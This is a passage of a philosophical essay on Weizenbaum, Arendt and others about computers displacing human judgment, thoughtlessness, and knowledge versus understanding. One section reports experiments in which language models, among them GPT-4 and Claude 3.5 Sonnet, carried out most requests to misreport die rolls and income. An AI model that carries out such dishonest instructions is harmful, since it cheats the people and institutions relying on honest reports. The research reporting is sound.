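Weizenbaum became a critic largely because of how people received ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version imitates a psychotherapist who mostly reflects patients' remarks back to them. The program looks for a keyword in the user's sentence, splits the sentence around it and fits the pieces into a stock reply. ELIZA may respond to "I am unhappy" by asking how long the user has been unhappy, and may respond to "I am thirty-four" in the same way. Angus explains that Weizenbaum chose this style of therapy because the patient supplies all the knowledge of the world, so the program needs none.

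The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, from a lecture on the book, lists three reactions to ELIZA that shocked Weizenbaum. People wanted private conversations with the program. Therapists suggested automated therapy, and the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues wrote in 1966 that a computer could handle several hundred patients an hour. Others believed ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language, though Weizenbaum had argued that no general solution was possible. Apprich's *Talking Machines* quotes his admission that he had not realized that brief use of a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

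The users' reaction shows how easily people see understanding in text. The therapists' reaction is perhaps more troubling, because it suggests they thought of their work as a technique before any machine could do it.

Some years after ELIZA, Weizenbaum (1972) argued in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* that computers could change people's image of themselves, as the microscope had. By letting people see microorganisms, the microscope helped to discredit the belief that disease was a punishment from God. Weizenbaum thought that the computer's most important effects would also be indirect, and that people were already letting technology determine which questions they asked. He wrote that an ordinary person would ask whether something is good, while the question in technology is whether it will work. In the same way, an agency that is busy comparing software for penalizing late reports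 may never ask whether it should penalize them.

### Deciding, choosing and the tasks computers ought not to have

Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes the book's central distinction as one between deciding and choosing. Deciding is computational, so programmers can eventually get a machine to do it, while choosing comes from judgment and takes in non-mathematical factors such as emotions. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* adds insight and cultural wisdom to these factors.

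A chess program decides on a move by picking the one with the highest score, but it did not choose winning as its goal. The caseworker likewise decides when he compares a score of 0.71 with a cut-off, while whoever settled how bad it is to penalize a blameless claimant made a choice. In ordinary English, "decide" and "choose" are often interchangeable.

In a passage that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, adding that they can also flip coins in very sophisticated ways. He grants that they may even get the right answer. But he thinks they ought not to be given such tasks, because they would reach their answers "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* gives law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as examples. Front Porch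 Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his general view that, however intelligent machines become, "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans".

McCarthy took the book to claim that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied by quoting the book, where he had written that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could attain. So his moral claim is meant to hold however capable machines become, but some of his reasons for it depend more than he admits on what machines are like.

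The simplest objection is that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This objection depends entirely on computers lacking wisdom, as the word "now" indicates, and it would no longer apply if someone built a wise computer.

He also argues that a computer's intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs because a computer doesn't acquire its knowledge by living a human life. This too is a claim about machines, but about how they learn rather than how much they can do. It also requires a moral premise, perhaps that a claimant is entitled to an official who could imagine from his own experience what it is like to depend on a brother.

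Another reason concerns responsibility. In the 1972 essay, Weizenbaum praises Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics, because, programming errors aside, a user who disputes one of its results must be disputing a specific mathematical theory. Many government and military systems had no such theory behind them, and programmers had patched them until they worked. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes his conclusion that with such systems nobody is responsible any longer and there is "no basis on which one can challenge" the output. The objection applies to some programs, such as large neural networks, but not to the thirty-day rule, since anyone can read the rule and say what is wrong with it.

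Only the argument about people's image of themselves does not depend on the machine's shortcomings. Weizenbaum told McCarthy that a surgeon has to see the patient as an object while cutting but should keep some sense of the whole person, and that nobody should ever encourage patients to see *themselves* as objects. He feared that therapy by computer would encourage this, and would spread an image of human beings that would do too much damage to human culture. If he was right, a better program would not help, because the harm would come from the delegation itself. But whether patients do come to see themselves this way is an empirical question, and he offered no evidence beyond the comparison with surgeons.

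### What reviewers objected to

Even readers who saw merit in the book disliked its tone. Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, thought that "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" obscured its important concerns. McCarthy and Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist, also criticized its arguments.

Weizenbaum compared machine therapy to lobotomy, which "cures" some disorders but does terrible harm. McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. If damage to a patient's self-image also counts as a failure to cure, researchers can look for it in trials, as they look for a drug's side effects, and don't need to rule out machine therapy in advance.

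McCarthy disputed the claim that computers must remain alien by pointing to people who can neither see nor hear and who still develop a view of the world surprisingly similar to other people's. The example shows that a person can do without a great deal of ordinary experience. But these people have bodies, get hungry and grow up among others who care for them, so the example is weak evidence about a machine with no such life.

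Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduces the book to an informal argument that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. Its premises are that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because they must ignore whatever language can't describe.

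Buchanan thought the idea of a whole person was too vague to apply. Voters, for instance, want to be anonymous, and a welfare claimant might prefer an official who knows nothing about her beyond the file. He warned that people could take the argument as far as ranking the worst human decision-maker above the best possible program, which would be hard to defend wherever formulas are more accurate.

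Buchanan's own answer was to have a competent manager who understands the basis of a program's output and remains able and willing to override it, helped by programs that can show how they reached their results. This is sensible, but erosion and surrender would reduce the manager's ability and willingness, respectively, to override the program.

Buchanan criticized Weizenbaum most harshly for his reluctance to give reasons. Weizenbaum had asked of the duty not to treat life as an object, "Why does it have to be explained?" Buchanan replied that the public can't make informed decisions about research if scientists won't explain why they continue it or stop. Stephen Downes finds a similar weakness in Weizenbaum's two criteria for research that scientists should reject: that the very idea would disgust any civilized person, and that it would have irreversible side effects nobody could entirely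 foresee.

Weizenbaum's example of the latter was automatic speech recognition, which people now use for everyday tasks such as dictating shopping lists. His fear that governments would use it to eavesdrop was reasonable. Still, as Buchanan noted, almost any research interesting enough to matter in the next century would fail that test.

Angus was much more sympathetic, but he thought the book lacked an account of judgment. Weizenbaum emphasizes what calculation leaves out, above all the context that people bring from their bodies and history. Angus objected that if good thinking just means staying within a context, nobody could criticize the context they grew up in, and Weizenbaum could not have criticized his own profession. One possible account of judgment is Arendt's enlarged mentality, which involves testing a judgment against standpoints other than one's own.

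### Can calculation replace judgment at all?

The philosopher Daniel Stader (2024) thinks that this whole tradition is inconsistent. Arendt, Weizenbaum and their successors say that judgment is utterly unlike calculation, and also that calculation is replacing it. If they are so different, Stader asks, how can one replace the other? The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To judge is to connect a particular case with something general in the light of a purpose, such as health or justice. People inherit these purposes from a shared tradition, and nobody can spell them out completely or foresee everything they will require.
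2. A calculation works on definite inputs within a framework that someone fixed beforehand. It has no purpose of its own and can't question the framework.
3. People therefore have to judge before the calculation, when they settle what to count and how, and again afterwards, when they settle what the result means.
4. So calculation never does the work of judgment and can't replace it.

Stader applies this to neural networks too, because people select their data and goals. It also changes the diagnosis of Vietnam. On Stader's account, the planners did use judgment, but they wrongly judged their calculations to be an adequate picture of reality.

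Stader thinks the danger lies in using calculations without examining them. Every calculation contains earlier judgments that nobody reconsiders while it runs, so people who rely on the output rely on a prejudice, in the neutral sense of a judgment made in advance. Nobody can live without such prejudices, but people can use them with or without knowing where they came from. Stader therefore wants developers to disclose the human judgments and data behind a system, more than its technical workings.

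One example is Delphi, a research program trained on 1.7 million moral judgments from online workers. When Stader asked it whether one may kill a tyrant, its answer was that this was wrong, but capitalizing "Tyrant" changed the answer to okay. Users who know how Delphi produces its answers can treat them as a curiosity, but others may take them for moral advice.

Stader is right about responsibility. An official who says that the computer decided is leaving out the people who chose the rule, the data and how to use the result. But step 4 doesn't follow from the earlier steps, because one thing can replace another without doing what it did. Suppose a court began to settle custody disputes by tossing a coin. A coin toss isn't a judgment, and somebody would have had to judge that using one was acceptable, but the court would still have replaced its judgments about children with coin tosses.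 Stader's argument shows at most that a calculation can't *be* a judgment, which Weizenbaum could accept because it is part of his complaint.

Someone is always judging, but it also matters who judges and what they judge. The policy staff who wrote the thirty-day rule made judgments about kinds of claimants, but nobody judged the case of the woman whose brother was in hospital. Mowshowitz (1977) described the general pattern in *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*. He argued that when organizations bring in computer systems, policy issues turn into technical questions, and some decision-makers get fewer opportunities for independent judgment because analyzing means displaces exploring ends.

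The old worry therefore survives Stader's argument as a worry about displacement. Stader's "unreflected use" is very nearly surrender, and the paper's closing warning that it could impoverish people's capacity for reflective judgment is a fear of erosion. To that extent Stader has renamed the problem. The renaming is still useful, because the proposed remedy works for one part of the problem and not for another. A caseworker who learns that 0.71 summarizes what his colleagues did in the past, and that the data did not include a relative's illness, has a reason to look beyond the score. But even if the agency published the thirty-day rule together with every judgment that went into it, the caseworker would still only type in the facts.

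## Thinking, and acting without it

A caseworker who only types in the facts can be quick and accurate and know the regulation well, but Arendt would still have called him thoughtless if he never stopped to ask what he was taking part in. She came to believe that thinking is different from the intelligence people use to solve problems, and that people who don't think can do great wrong without particularly wanting to.

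### Truth and meaning

Arendt adapted her distinction from Kant, who separated the intellect, with which we seek knowledge we can verify, from reason, with which we also ask about things nobody can know for certain. She calls the intellect's activity cognition, or knowing, which aims at truth, and reason's activity thinking, which aims at meaning. In her unfinished last book, *The Life of the Mind*, she writes that "truth and meaning are not the same" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2014).

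An official who wants to know how much money his office recovered last year can look it up, and that settles the question. He may also wonder what it means to run a benefit for poor people in which a late letter counts as an offense. He can't look that up, and if he reaches a view on Monday he may well abandon it on Tuesday. Arendt compares thinking to the web of Penelope, who keeps undoing her own weaving in Homer's *Odyssey*. According to Formosa, in *Thinking, Conscience and Acting in Times of Crises*, Arendt accepts that people also think while they pursue knowledge, but regards such thinking as a mere tool. An engineer could therefore design an excellent benefits system without thinking in her sense.

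In *Thinking and Moral Considerations* (1971), Arendt concludes that if thinking has anything to do with telling right from wrong, it can't be a privilege of the few, since we expect everyone to tell right from wrong. She also concludes that thinking can't produce a code of conduct, because its results always remain open to question. She therefore has to explain how thinking could affect what anyone does if it never settles anything.

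### From thinking to conduct

Arendt's explanation has roughly four steps:

1. Thinking is a silent conversation with oneself, in which the same person asks and answers.
2. Someone who has such conversations must go on living with the other party to them, and so has a reason not to do things that would make that company unbearable.
3. The conversation loosens fixed rules. A rule that seemed obvious while she was busy applying it looks doubtful once she stops to examine it.
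4. When she can no longer lean on the rule, she has to look at the case itself. Her judgment is then free to work.

The second step comes from Socrates' claim in Plato's *Gorgias* that it is better to suffer wrong than to do it. Arendt takes this to mean that someone who has suffered wrong can still be a friend to himself, while someone who commits murder must live with a murderer. On her reading, conscience is the expectation of having to face oneself when alone.

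In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), Arendt applied this to the Germans who had refused to take part in Nazi crimes. She thought they refused because they were "unwilling to live together with a murderer—themselves", and less because they still held to the commandment against killing. Refusing for this reason took no great intelligence or moral sophistication. The respectable people who exchanged their principles for Nazi ones had consciences that worked automatically, applying whatever rules they had learned.

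Formosa doubts that the second step works for most people. Socrates valued the examined life above everything else, but plenty of people will put up with some self-disapproval for money or power. They can also deceive themselves or get used to what they do. A person also doesn't need to be friends with herself to think, since enemies can hold a conversation too. Arendt admits that some people would be happy with a villain for company.

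The fourth step also has a gap. A person who has rejected a bad rule by thinking about it may be left with no standard at all, and Arendt concedes that nihilism is always a danger of thinking. Vetlesen, in *Perception, Empathy, and Judgment*, also doubts that anyone judges without prior categories. He argues that the Germans who broke the official rules must have held to some other principles. That seems right, but it is compatible with a more modest version of Arendt's claim, that thinking lets people choose among principles they would otherwise apply by habit.

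Even if every step holds, conscience in this sense only rules actions out. Arendt thought this mattered mainly in emergencies, when everyone else is joining in and a refusal is conspicuous enough to count as an action.

### What Arendt saw in Eichmann

Arendt developed most of this after watching Eichmann on trial. He had been very effective at organizing deportations, and she didn't think he was stupid or unaware of where the trains went. But she wrote that he "never realized what he was doing". Butler (2014) points out in *Hannah Arendt's challenge to Adolf Eichmann* that Arendt reserved the word "thinking" for something more reflective than conscious activity. The philosopher Christoph Menke, in an excerpt published by Public Seminar, takes her to mean that Eichmann couldn't consider what he did in light of an alternative or from another person's point of view.

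Arendt gives two examples in her 1964 text. Nazi directives told officials to avoid "unnecessary hardships", and when a police examiner suggested that these words sounded ironic when applied to people about to be killed, Eichmann didn't understand him. In the autumn of 1944, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered a stop to the deportations. Eichmann saw this order as unlawful because it went against Hitler's will.

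Eichmann also told the court that he had lived by Kant's ethics. Vetlesen recounts from Arendt's book that he gave a roughly correct definition of the categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on rules one could want everybody to follow. He admitted that he had stopped living by it when he took on the extermination of the Jews, and said he had consoled himself with the thought that he was no longer master of his own deeds. Someone used to questioning himself would presumably have found that thought hard to accept.

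Arendt drew a question from Eichmann's trial more than a theory. She asked whether thinking itself, whatever its subject, could be among the things that make people abstain from evil, or even "condition" them against it. Formosa takes "condition" to mean only that people who think are less likely to do or support evil. Because this is a claim about likelihood, a few counterexamples don't refute it, and Eichmann's case alone can't establish it.

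### Three doubts about the diagnosis

Vetlesen thinks that Eichmann lacked empathy. Survivors broke down while testifying in front of him, and by most reports, including Arendt's, he was unmoved. In Vetlesen's account, a person has to perceive that somebody's welfare is at stake before judging what to do about it, and this perception takes feeling as well as intellect. Eichmann saw files and figures instead of people, so he failed at perception, before judgment began. Vetlesen adds that Arendt could hardly have reached this diagnosis, because she treated both thinking and judging as purely intellectual. He admits that he can't prove Eichmann was insensitive, just as Arendt couldn't prove he was thoughtless.

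Arendt wanted a form of judgment that emotion and self-interest could not sway. This makes some sense because Eichmann mostly worked far from his victims, and empathy is weakest toward people one never meets. He would have had to bring them to mind before he could feel anything for them, and Arendt considered bringing absent things to mind part of thinking. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Thinking and Transcendence* (2014) similarly argues that people who examine themselves must partly see themselves as others do.

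But a skilled interrogator is also good at taking another person's point of view, and uses that skill to break him. So representing other people's standpoints can't be enough if one doesn't care about them, and to that extent Vetlesen is right.

Historical evidence raises a different doubt. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* examines Eichmann's 1957 conversations in Argentina with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS, and Eichmann's own writings from that period. Among sympathizers, Eichmann was a proud and committed Nazi. He said he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews they had counted in Europe. This evidence suggests he was at least partly playing a role to save his life when he appeared in Jerusalem as a dull functionary.

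This contradicts Arendt's 1971 definition of the banality of evil as monstrous deeds that nobody could trace to wickedness, pathology or ideological conviction in the person who did them. Her defenders reply that she was describing a shallow man, not a mild one. Luban notes that she had probably read extracts from the Sassen interviews in *Life* magazine before the trial. In them Eichmann talks about deporting Hungarian Jews to Auschwitz in the same flat tone he uses to describe a bacon and onion snack he shared with a colonel. A man can adopt a ready-made ideology without ever examining it, and Formosa observes that people often use the results of somebody's thinking as unthinkingly as they used the old rules.

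On this reply, thoughtlessness can go together with fervent belief, so Eichmann may well have been thoughtless. But he is then no longer an example of great evil without an evil motive, which was what had startled Arendt. Luban discusses a third explanation, that Eichmann knew quite well that his work was evil and carried on for the sake of his career. Luban finds much merit in this explanation but thinks it underrates how much Eichmann wanted respectable people to think well of him.

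Heidegger is the most awkward case for Arendt's view that thinking makes people less likely to support evil. He had been her teacher and she regarded him as a model of thoughtfulness, yet he joined the Nazi party. Formosa replies on her behalf that she distinguished critical from professional thinkers. A critical thinker such as Socrates treats his conclusions as tentative until he has tested them on other people, who may see what he has missed. A professional thinker, whether or not he is paid to think, believes he can reach his conclusions alone and then announce them.

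This is a plausible account of what went wrong with Heidegger, but it changes Arendt's thesis. The restraint now comes from thinking combined with a habit of exposing one's thoughts to others, not from "thinking as such". Formosa also says that critical thinking can't survive for long where people aren't free to speak. If so, a dictatorship would remove the safeguard just when people needed it.

### Do automated systems make people thoughtless?

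Dan McQuillan, who teaches computing at Goldsmiths in London, has applied Arendt's idea to artificial intelligence, notably in *Resisting AI* (2022). He fears that people who work with these systems will lose the ability to question instructions and will stop reflecting on the consequences. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh takes up the same worry in *The Political Philosophy of AI* (2022), where Eichmann serves as a warning that people can do harm by just doing their jobs. Neither is predicting that welfare clerks will turn into Eichmanns. The argument comes to something like this:

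1. The system's output is opaque, so the operator can't tell how it came about or where it might be wrong.
2. The output has statistical authority. It draws on thousands of cases, and the operator has only her own impression to set against it.
3. The operator's task shrinks to compliance. She enters data and passes on the result.
4. People who can't examine an output, assume it is correct and have nothing left to decide will tend to stop asking what they are doing.
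5. So automated systems encourage thoughtlessness.

How opaque a system is depends on its design. A large neural network is opaque, but a risk score that adds up six weighted numbers is nearly as easy to inspect as the thirty-day rule. A language model's draft comes with reasons that the caseworker can examine and dispute, though those reasons may not be what produced the conclusion.

The output's authority depends partly on how the office presents it. "High risk" sounds like a finding about the claimant, while a label that mentions colleagues' past decisions encourages caseworkers to ask whether those decisions were right. Even so, a caseworker who remembers forty files may feel intimidated by a statistic based on ten thousand, however plainly it is worded.

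Managers have more influence than software over whether the operator has anything left to decide. With the same score, a caseworker can be free to use his own judgment or can end up just passing the score on, depending on his workload and whether he must write a justification each time he departs from it.

The fourth premise is about people, and no designer can settle whether it is true. Vetlesen supports it somewhat with an argument about modern administration in general. He argues that when each official handles only part of a case and never meets the person concerned, officials become less able to imagine that person and less inclined to feel responsible. He thinks we should still demand that officials not let themselves become incapable of judging, though he suspects this is asking too much.

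But Eichmann himself is a poor illustration of that premise. By Luban's account, his position let him use his talents as a negotiator and organizer, so he was thoughtless in a job that left much room for initiative. A clerk whose job is typing, on the other hand, has her mind free for much of the day and may think about the office more than her manager does. Narrow tasks probably make thoughtlessness easier, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

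Arendt would also have objected to using the argument as an excuse. She wrote in 1964 that an adult who is said to obey in fact supports the organization that gives the orders, so we should ask him why he supported it. A caseworker who passes along a score he no longer thinks about supports the agency in the same way.

### Cheating through a machine

Researchers can't observe inner dialogue, but they can test whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments on this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). They used a standard test in which participants see a die roll and report the number, earning one cent for each point they report. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

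In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people in the United States either to report for themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| Program following rules | Said which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
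| Program trained on examples | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest dataset | about 50% |
| Program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The researchers had expected people to cheat more when they could avoid spelling out the lie. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has told the program to lie, while someone who turns a dial toward profit has only expressed a preference. They had not expected honesty to drop from 95 to 75 percent among people who wrote explicit rules, who could not cheat without spelling out the lie.

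The lowest figure needs some care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who moved the dial one notch from that setting counted as a partial cheat. But the main results held when the researchers analyzed the size of the reported numbers instead, and when they relabeled the dial.

In a second study with 801 people, those in the delegation groups could either use the program or report for themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty was much the same as in the first study.

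In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a language model. They said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked the model for more cheating than the human. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 percent of the requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 percent. Many of the human agents reported honestly instead, though they stood to lose a bonus.

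A fourth study replaced the die roll with declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Here people did intend slightly more cheating through a machine. On average, they wanted it to declare 82.9 percent of their income, against 85.0 percent for a human agent. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, and the models with roughly 60 to 95 percent. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard the researchers tried was an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty were much less effective on the three newer models tested.

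The experiments are good evidence that delegation can weaken moral restraint and that the interface has a large effect. With the same task and payoffs, honesty fell from about 75 to 15 percent when participants set a goal instead of writing rules. The experiments also show that replacing a human agent with a machine can remove a second safeguard, because a person may refuse a dishonest instruction.

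*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation can also make people behave better, in a game where players must together contribute enough to avert a shared loss. It describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who had another person decide how much money to donate for them tended to pick the agents who would give least. So delegating to a person can also provide the moral cover that Köbis and colleagues found with machines.

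The experiments bear less directly on McQuillan's worry because their participants gave instructions to a machine, whereas the caseworker receives its output. The participants more closely resemble a manager who orders software that will "maximize recoveries" and doesn't ask how.

It is also unclear whether the participants who cheated were thoughtless in Arendt's sense. Köbis and colleagues explain the results by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest, which is close to her idea that people have to live with themselves. On that explanation, the participants had a conscience, and the dial made it easier to cheat without troubling it, much as Formosa would expect. They may have known exactly what they were doing, since a separate group of people mostly predicted correctly what programs trained on the three datasets would do.

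But if people had been looking for cover, more of them should have delegated when the program offered it, which is what the researchers predicted. In the second study, about half delegated regardless of how they could give instructions. Perhaps they drifted into cheating once the dial was in front of them. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and responsibility, but found no clear pattern in the answers. It would help to have some participants write down, before setting the dial, which number they expect the program to report for each roll. If most of them then set the dial to accuracy, it would be fair to describe the participants who hadn't written anything down as thoughtless.

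## Knowing that something is so and understanding why

A caseworker can know that a decision is right without being able to say why. Suppose several years of audits have shown that a language model's drafts are very reliable, and the caseworker signs its draft accepting that the claimant had good cause for her late report. He now knows that she had good cause, much as someone who reads a thermometer knows the temperature. Then, while the model is down, he gets a file from a man who mentioned his new job to a security guard instead of a clerk. If the caseworker has no idea whether telling a guard instead of a clerk makes a difference, he didn't understand why the first decision was right.

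Understanding means grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases. Arendt wrote about it in the 1950s because she thought people had plenty of facts about totalitarian government but could not make sense of them. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, took up the subject decades later for different reasons.

### Arendt on information and understanding

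Arendt (1953), in *Understanding and Politics*, separates understanding from "correct information and scientific knowledge". She calls understanding "an unending activity" by which people come to terms with a changing reality and try to feel at home in it. She says that questionnaires, interviews and statistics will never produce this understanding, which is close to what she later called thinking, the search for meaning.

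Facts still matter in her account. People start with a rough understanding, such as the idea that the new regimes were tyrannies, and use it to decide what to investigate. Once they have the facts, they have to go back and ask whether "tyranny" was the right word. For instance, a welfare agency might learn that a third of late reports come from people whose relatives read their letters. It would still have to ask whether "late reporting" is a good name for what those people did.

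Arendt opens the essay by rejecting the common claim that one can't fight totalitarianism without understanding it. She says this is fortunately untrue, since otherwise the case would be hopeless. So people can act rightly on what they know before they understand it. But she offers no way to tell whether someone has understood, and if understanding never ends, it is hard to see how anyone could fail at it. Epistemologists are more helpful on this question.

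### What a person who understands can do

For most of the twentieth century, epistemologists wrote mainly about knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three objections to this focus. Catherine Elgin argued that science and art often aim at understanding, so a theory of knowledge can't account for their greatest achievements. Linda Zagzebski thought it one-sided to study intellectual virtues only as routes to knowledge. Jonathan Kvanvig argued that understanding is more valuable than any of its parts, such as truth or justification.

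These accounts of understanding share the idea that a person who understands grasps how things are connected. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, asks what a person gains in moving from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why. The eclipse occurred because the Moon passed in front of the Sun, but anyone can memorize that. To test whether someone understands it, one can ask for an explanation in their own words, ask about a new case, such as an eclipse of the Moon, or ask what would happen if the Moon's orbit weren't tilted (there would be a solar eclipse every month). Someone who had only memorized the answer would probably fail the second or third test.

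Explaining is perhaps the least reliable of these tests. Some mechanics understand engines very well but explain them badly, and an articulate student can repeat an explanation she doesn't understand.

### Is understanding just more knowledge?

According to a view that Grimm traces at least as far back as Aristotle, understanding why something happened means knowing its cause. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard objects with the example of a child whose father tells him that faulty wiring burned down their house. The child knows the cause but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't seem to understand why the house burned down.

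A defender of the old view can say that the child would understand if he also knew that a damaged wire heats up and that hot wires ignite wood. Grimm accepts that understanding is knowledge of causes, but thinks that a person must see how one thing depends on another, which takes more than agreeing to a sentence that says so.

Kvanvig tries to use luck to separate understanding from knowledge. Suppose someone can answer any question about the Comanche's long dominance of the southern plains after reading a book that is accurate only by chance. Most philosophers deny that a belief counts as knowledge if it is true by chance, but Kvanvig thinks this reader still understands the history. In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006), Grimm replies that luck can spoil understanding in the same way. Intuitions about such cases differ, and it isn't clear that anything could settle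 the disagreement.

Zagzebski proposed another difference, that nobody can understand something without being aware of understanding it. Grimm denies this too. There is also good evidence that people often think they understand something when they don't. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then had them write out step by step how the devices work. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. So a caseworker's feeling that he has understood a draft is weak evidence that he has.

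Understanding may not even require truth. Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, points out that science relies on models and idealizations that are strictly false. Physics students understand something about why a heated gas expands when they learn it from a model in which molecules take up no space.

Much of this dispute makes no difference for the caseworker, who lacks something on each of these views. But if understanding is only more knowledge, a system might give it to him by telling him more.

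### The transfer argument

Epistemologists use "testimony" for anything a person learns by being told. Most of what anyone knows about history or medicine comes from testimony. Several of them doubt that understanding travels the same way. Applied to automated systems, the argument goes:

1. A person can come to know that something is so by believing a reliable source, without having the source's grounds.
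2. Understanding why it is so involves abilities, such as explaining it, handling new cases and saying what would have changed the answer.
3. Nobody gains these abilities merely by believing a source.
4. A person who relies on a system's verdict may do nothing more than believe it.
5. So relying on a system's verdict can give a person knowledge without understanding.

The first premise can hold for software, since people also learn from thermometers. Some philosophers would question it because a program, unlike a witness, can't vouch for its output, but a thermometer can't vouch for its readings either. The caseworker does need reason to think the system is reliable, and he often won't have it.

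The third premise is more controversial, because teachers pass on understanding every day, apparently by telling students things. Zagzebski answers that a teacher can at best recreate the conditions in which students come to understand for themselves. This is plausible given how many "what if" questions there are. A supervisor can tell the caseworker that a guard doesn't count as the agency but a clerk does, and the caseworker may then wonder about an interpreter the agency hired for the day. Each answer helps, as each memo helped in Kant's regress, but at some point the caseworker has to go beyond what anyone has told him.

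The fourth premise applies very well to a risk score of 0.71, because the score comes without reasons. A language model's draft gives reasons as well as a conclusion. A caseworker who reads them, tests them on other cases and challenges them may end up understanding good cause better than he would have alone. The argument doesn't rule this out, nor does it show that anyone has lost understanding, since a caseworker who would otherwise have guessed didn't have that understanding in the first place.

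### Moral questions

Many people would take a doctor's word about a drug but find it odd to take anyone's word about right and wrong. The philosopher Alison Hills explains this in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) with the case of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realized that eating it raises moral issues. She asks a trustworthy friend instead of thinking about them herself. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

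Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor couldn't explain why, or say whether eating eggs is wrong too. Hills says moral understanding includes being able to follow another person's explanation, give one's own, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case from slightly different reasons. She thinks it matters for two main reasons. A morally good person does the right thing because of what makes it right, and so needs some grasp of what makes it right. People also owe each other justifications, and the only one Eleanor could give is that her friend told her so.

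The claimant might have both complaints about an official who excuses her because he is following the draft. He treated her fairly, but he didn't act on her reasons for reporting late. If the next claimant asks why she has to pay a penalty when the woman before her didn't, he can't explain.

Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), replies that asking for moral advice is ordinary and often admirable. Someone who knows he is biased, such as a manager choosing between a friend and a stranger for a job, does well to ask a colleague and act on her answer. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), adds an argument about risk. If I know that someone else is more likely to be right, and other people will suffer if I get it wrong, insisting on my own judgment exposes them to a danger I could have avoided. Doing that for the sake of my moral understanding would be self-indulgent.

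Enoch's argument seems right about what to do when a decision can't wait. A caseworker who knows that he gets harsh late in the day should defer to a fairer judge, and the claimant would surely prefer it. But the argument shows only that deferring can be the best choice available. Hills can accept that and still think the caseworker should want to understand why the decision is right, since he could defer today and work through the reasons tomorrow.

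Enoch's argument also requires the caseworker to know that the system judges better than he does. As with Nevada's success rate, he can know this only if somebody can still judge such cases without the system.

### Proofs that nobody can explain yet

The difference between knowing and understanding is unusually clear in mathematics, because a proof can establish a theorem beyond doubt and still leave readers baffled about why it is true. One example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof, from 1990, that any prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is 9 + 4.

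Zagier takes all the triples of positive whole numbers *x*, *y*, *z* for which *x*² + 4*yz* equals the prime *p*. For 13 there are three: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). A formula pairs off the triples and always leaves exactly one without a partner, here (1, 1, 3), so the number of triples is odd. The triples can also be paired by swapping *y* and *z*. Because their number is odd, this must also leave at least one without a partner. The swap doesn't change that triple, so *y* = *z*. Then *p* = *x*² + 4*y*² = *x*² + (2*y*)², which is a sum of two squares. For 13 the triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives 3² + 2².

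The pairing formula has three cases, and anyone good at school algebra can confirm that it works, but doing so doesn't show why it works. *Beyond World Models* (2025) uses Zagier's proof to distinguish verifying from understanding, and notes that many mathematicians find the proof easy to verify but hard to understand.

Mathematicians later found a picture that explains the formula. It shows a square with side *x* and a *y*-by-*z* rectangle attached to each side, like the sails of a windmill, with a total area of *p*. There is usually exactly one other way to cut the same outline into a square and four sails, and the formula turns one cutting into the other. The triple (1, 1, 3) makes a plus sign, which can be cut in only one way, so it has no partner. A person who understands the picture can also say what would happen if the number weren't prime. For 21 there are two plus signs, one thin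 and one fat, so the number of triples is even and the argument breaks down, and indeed 21 is not the sum of two squares.

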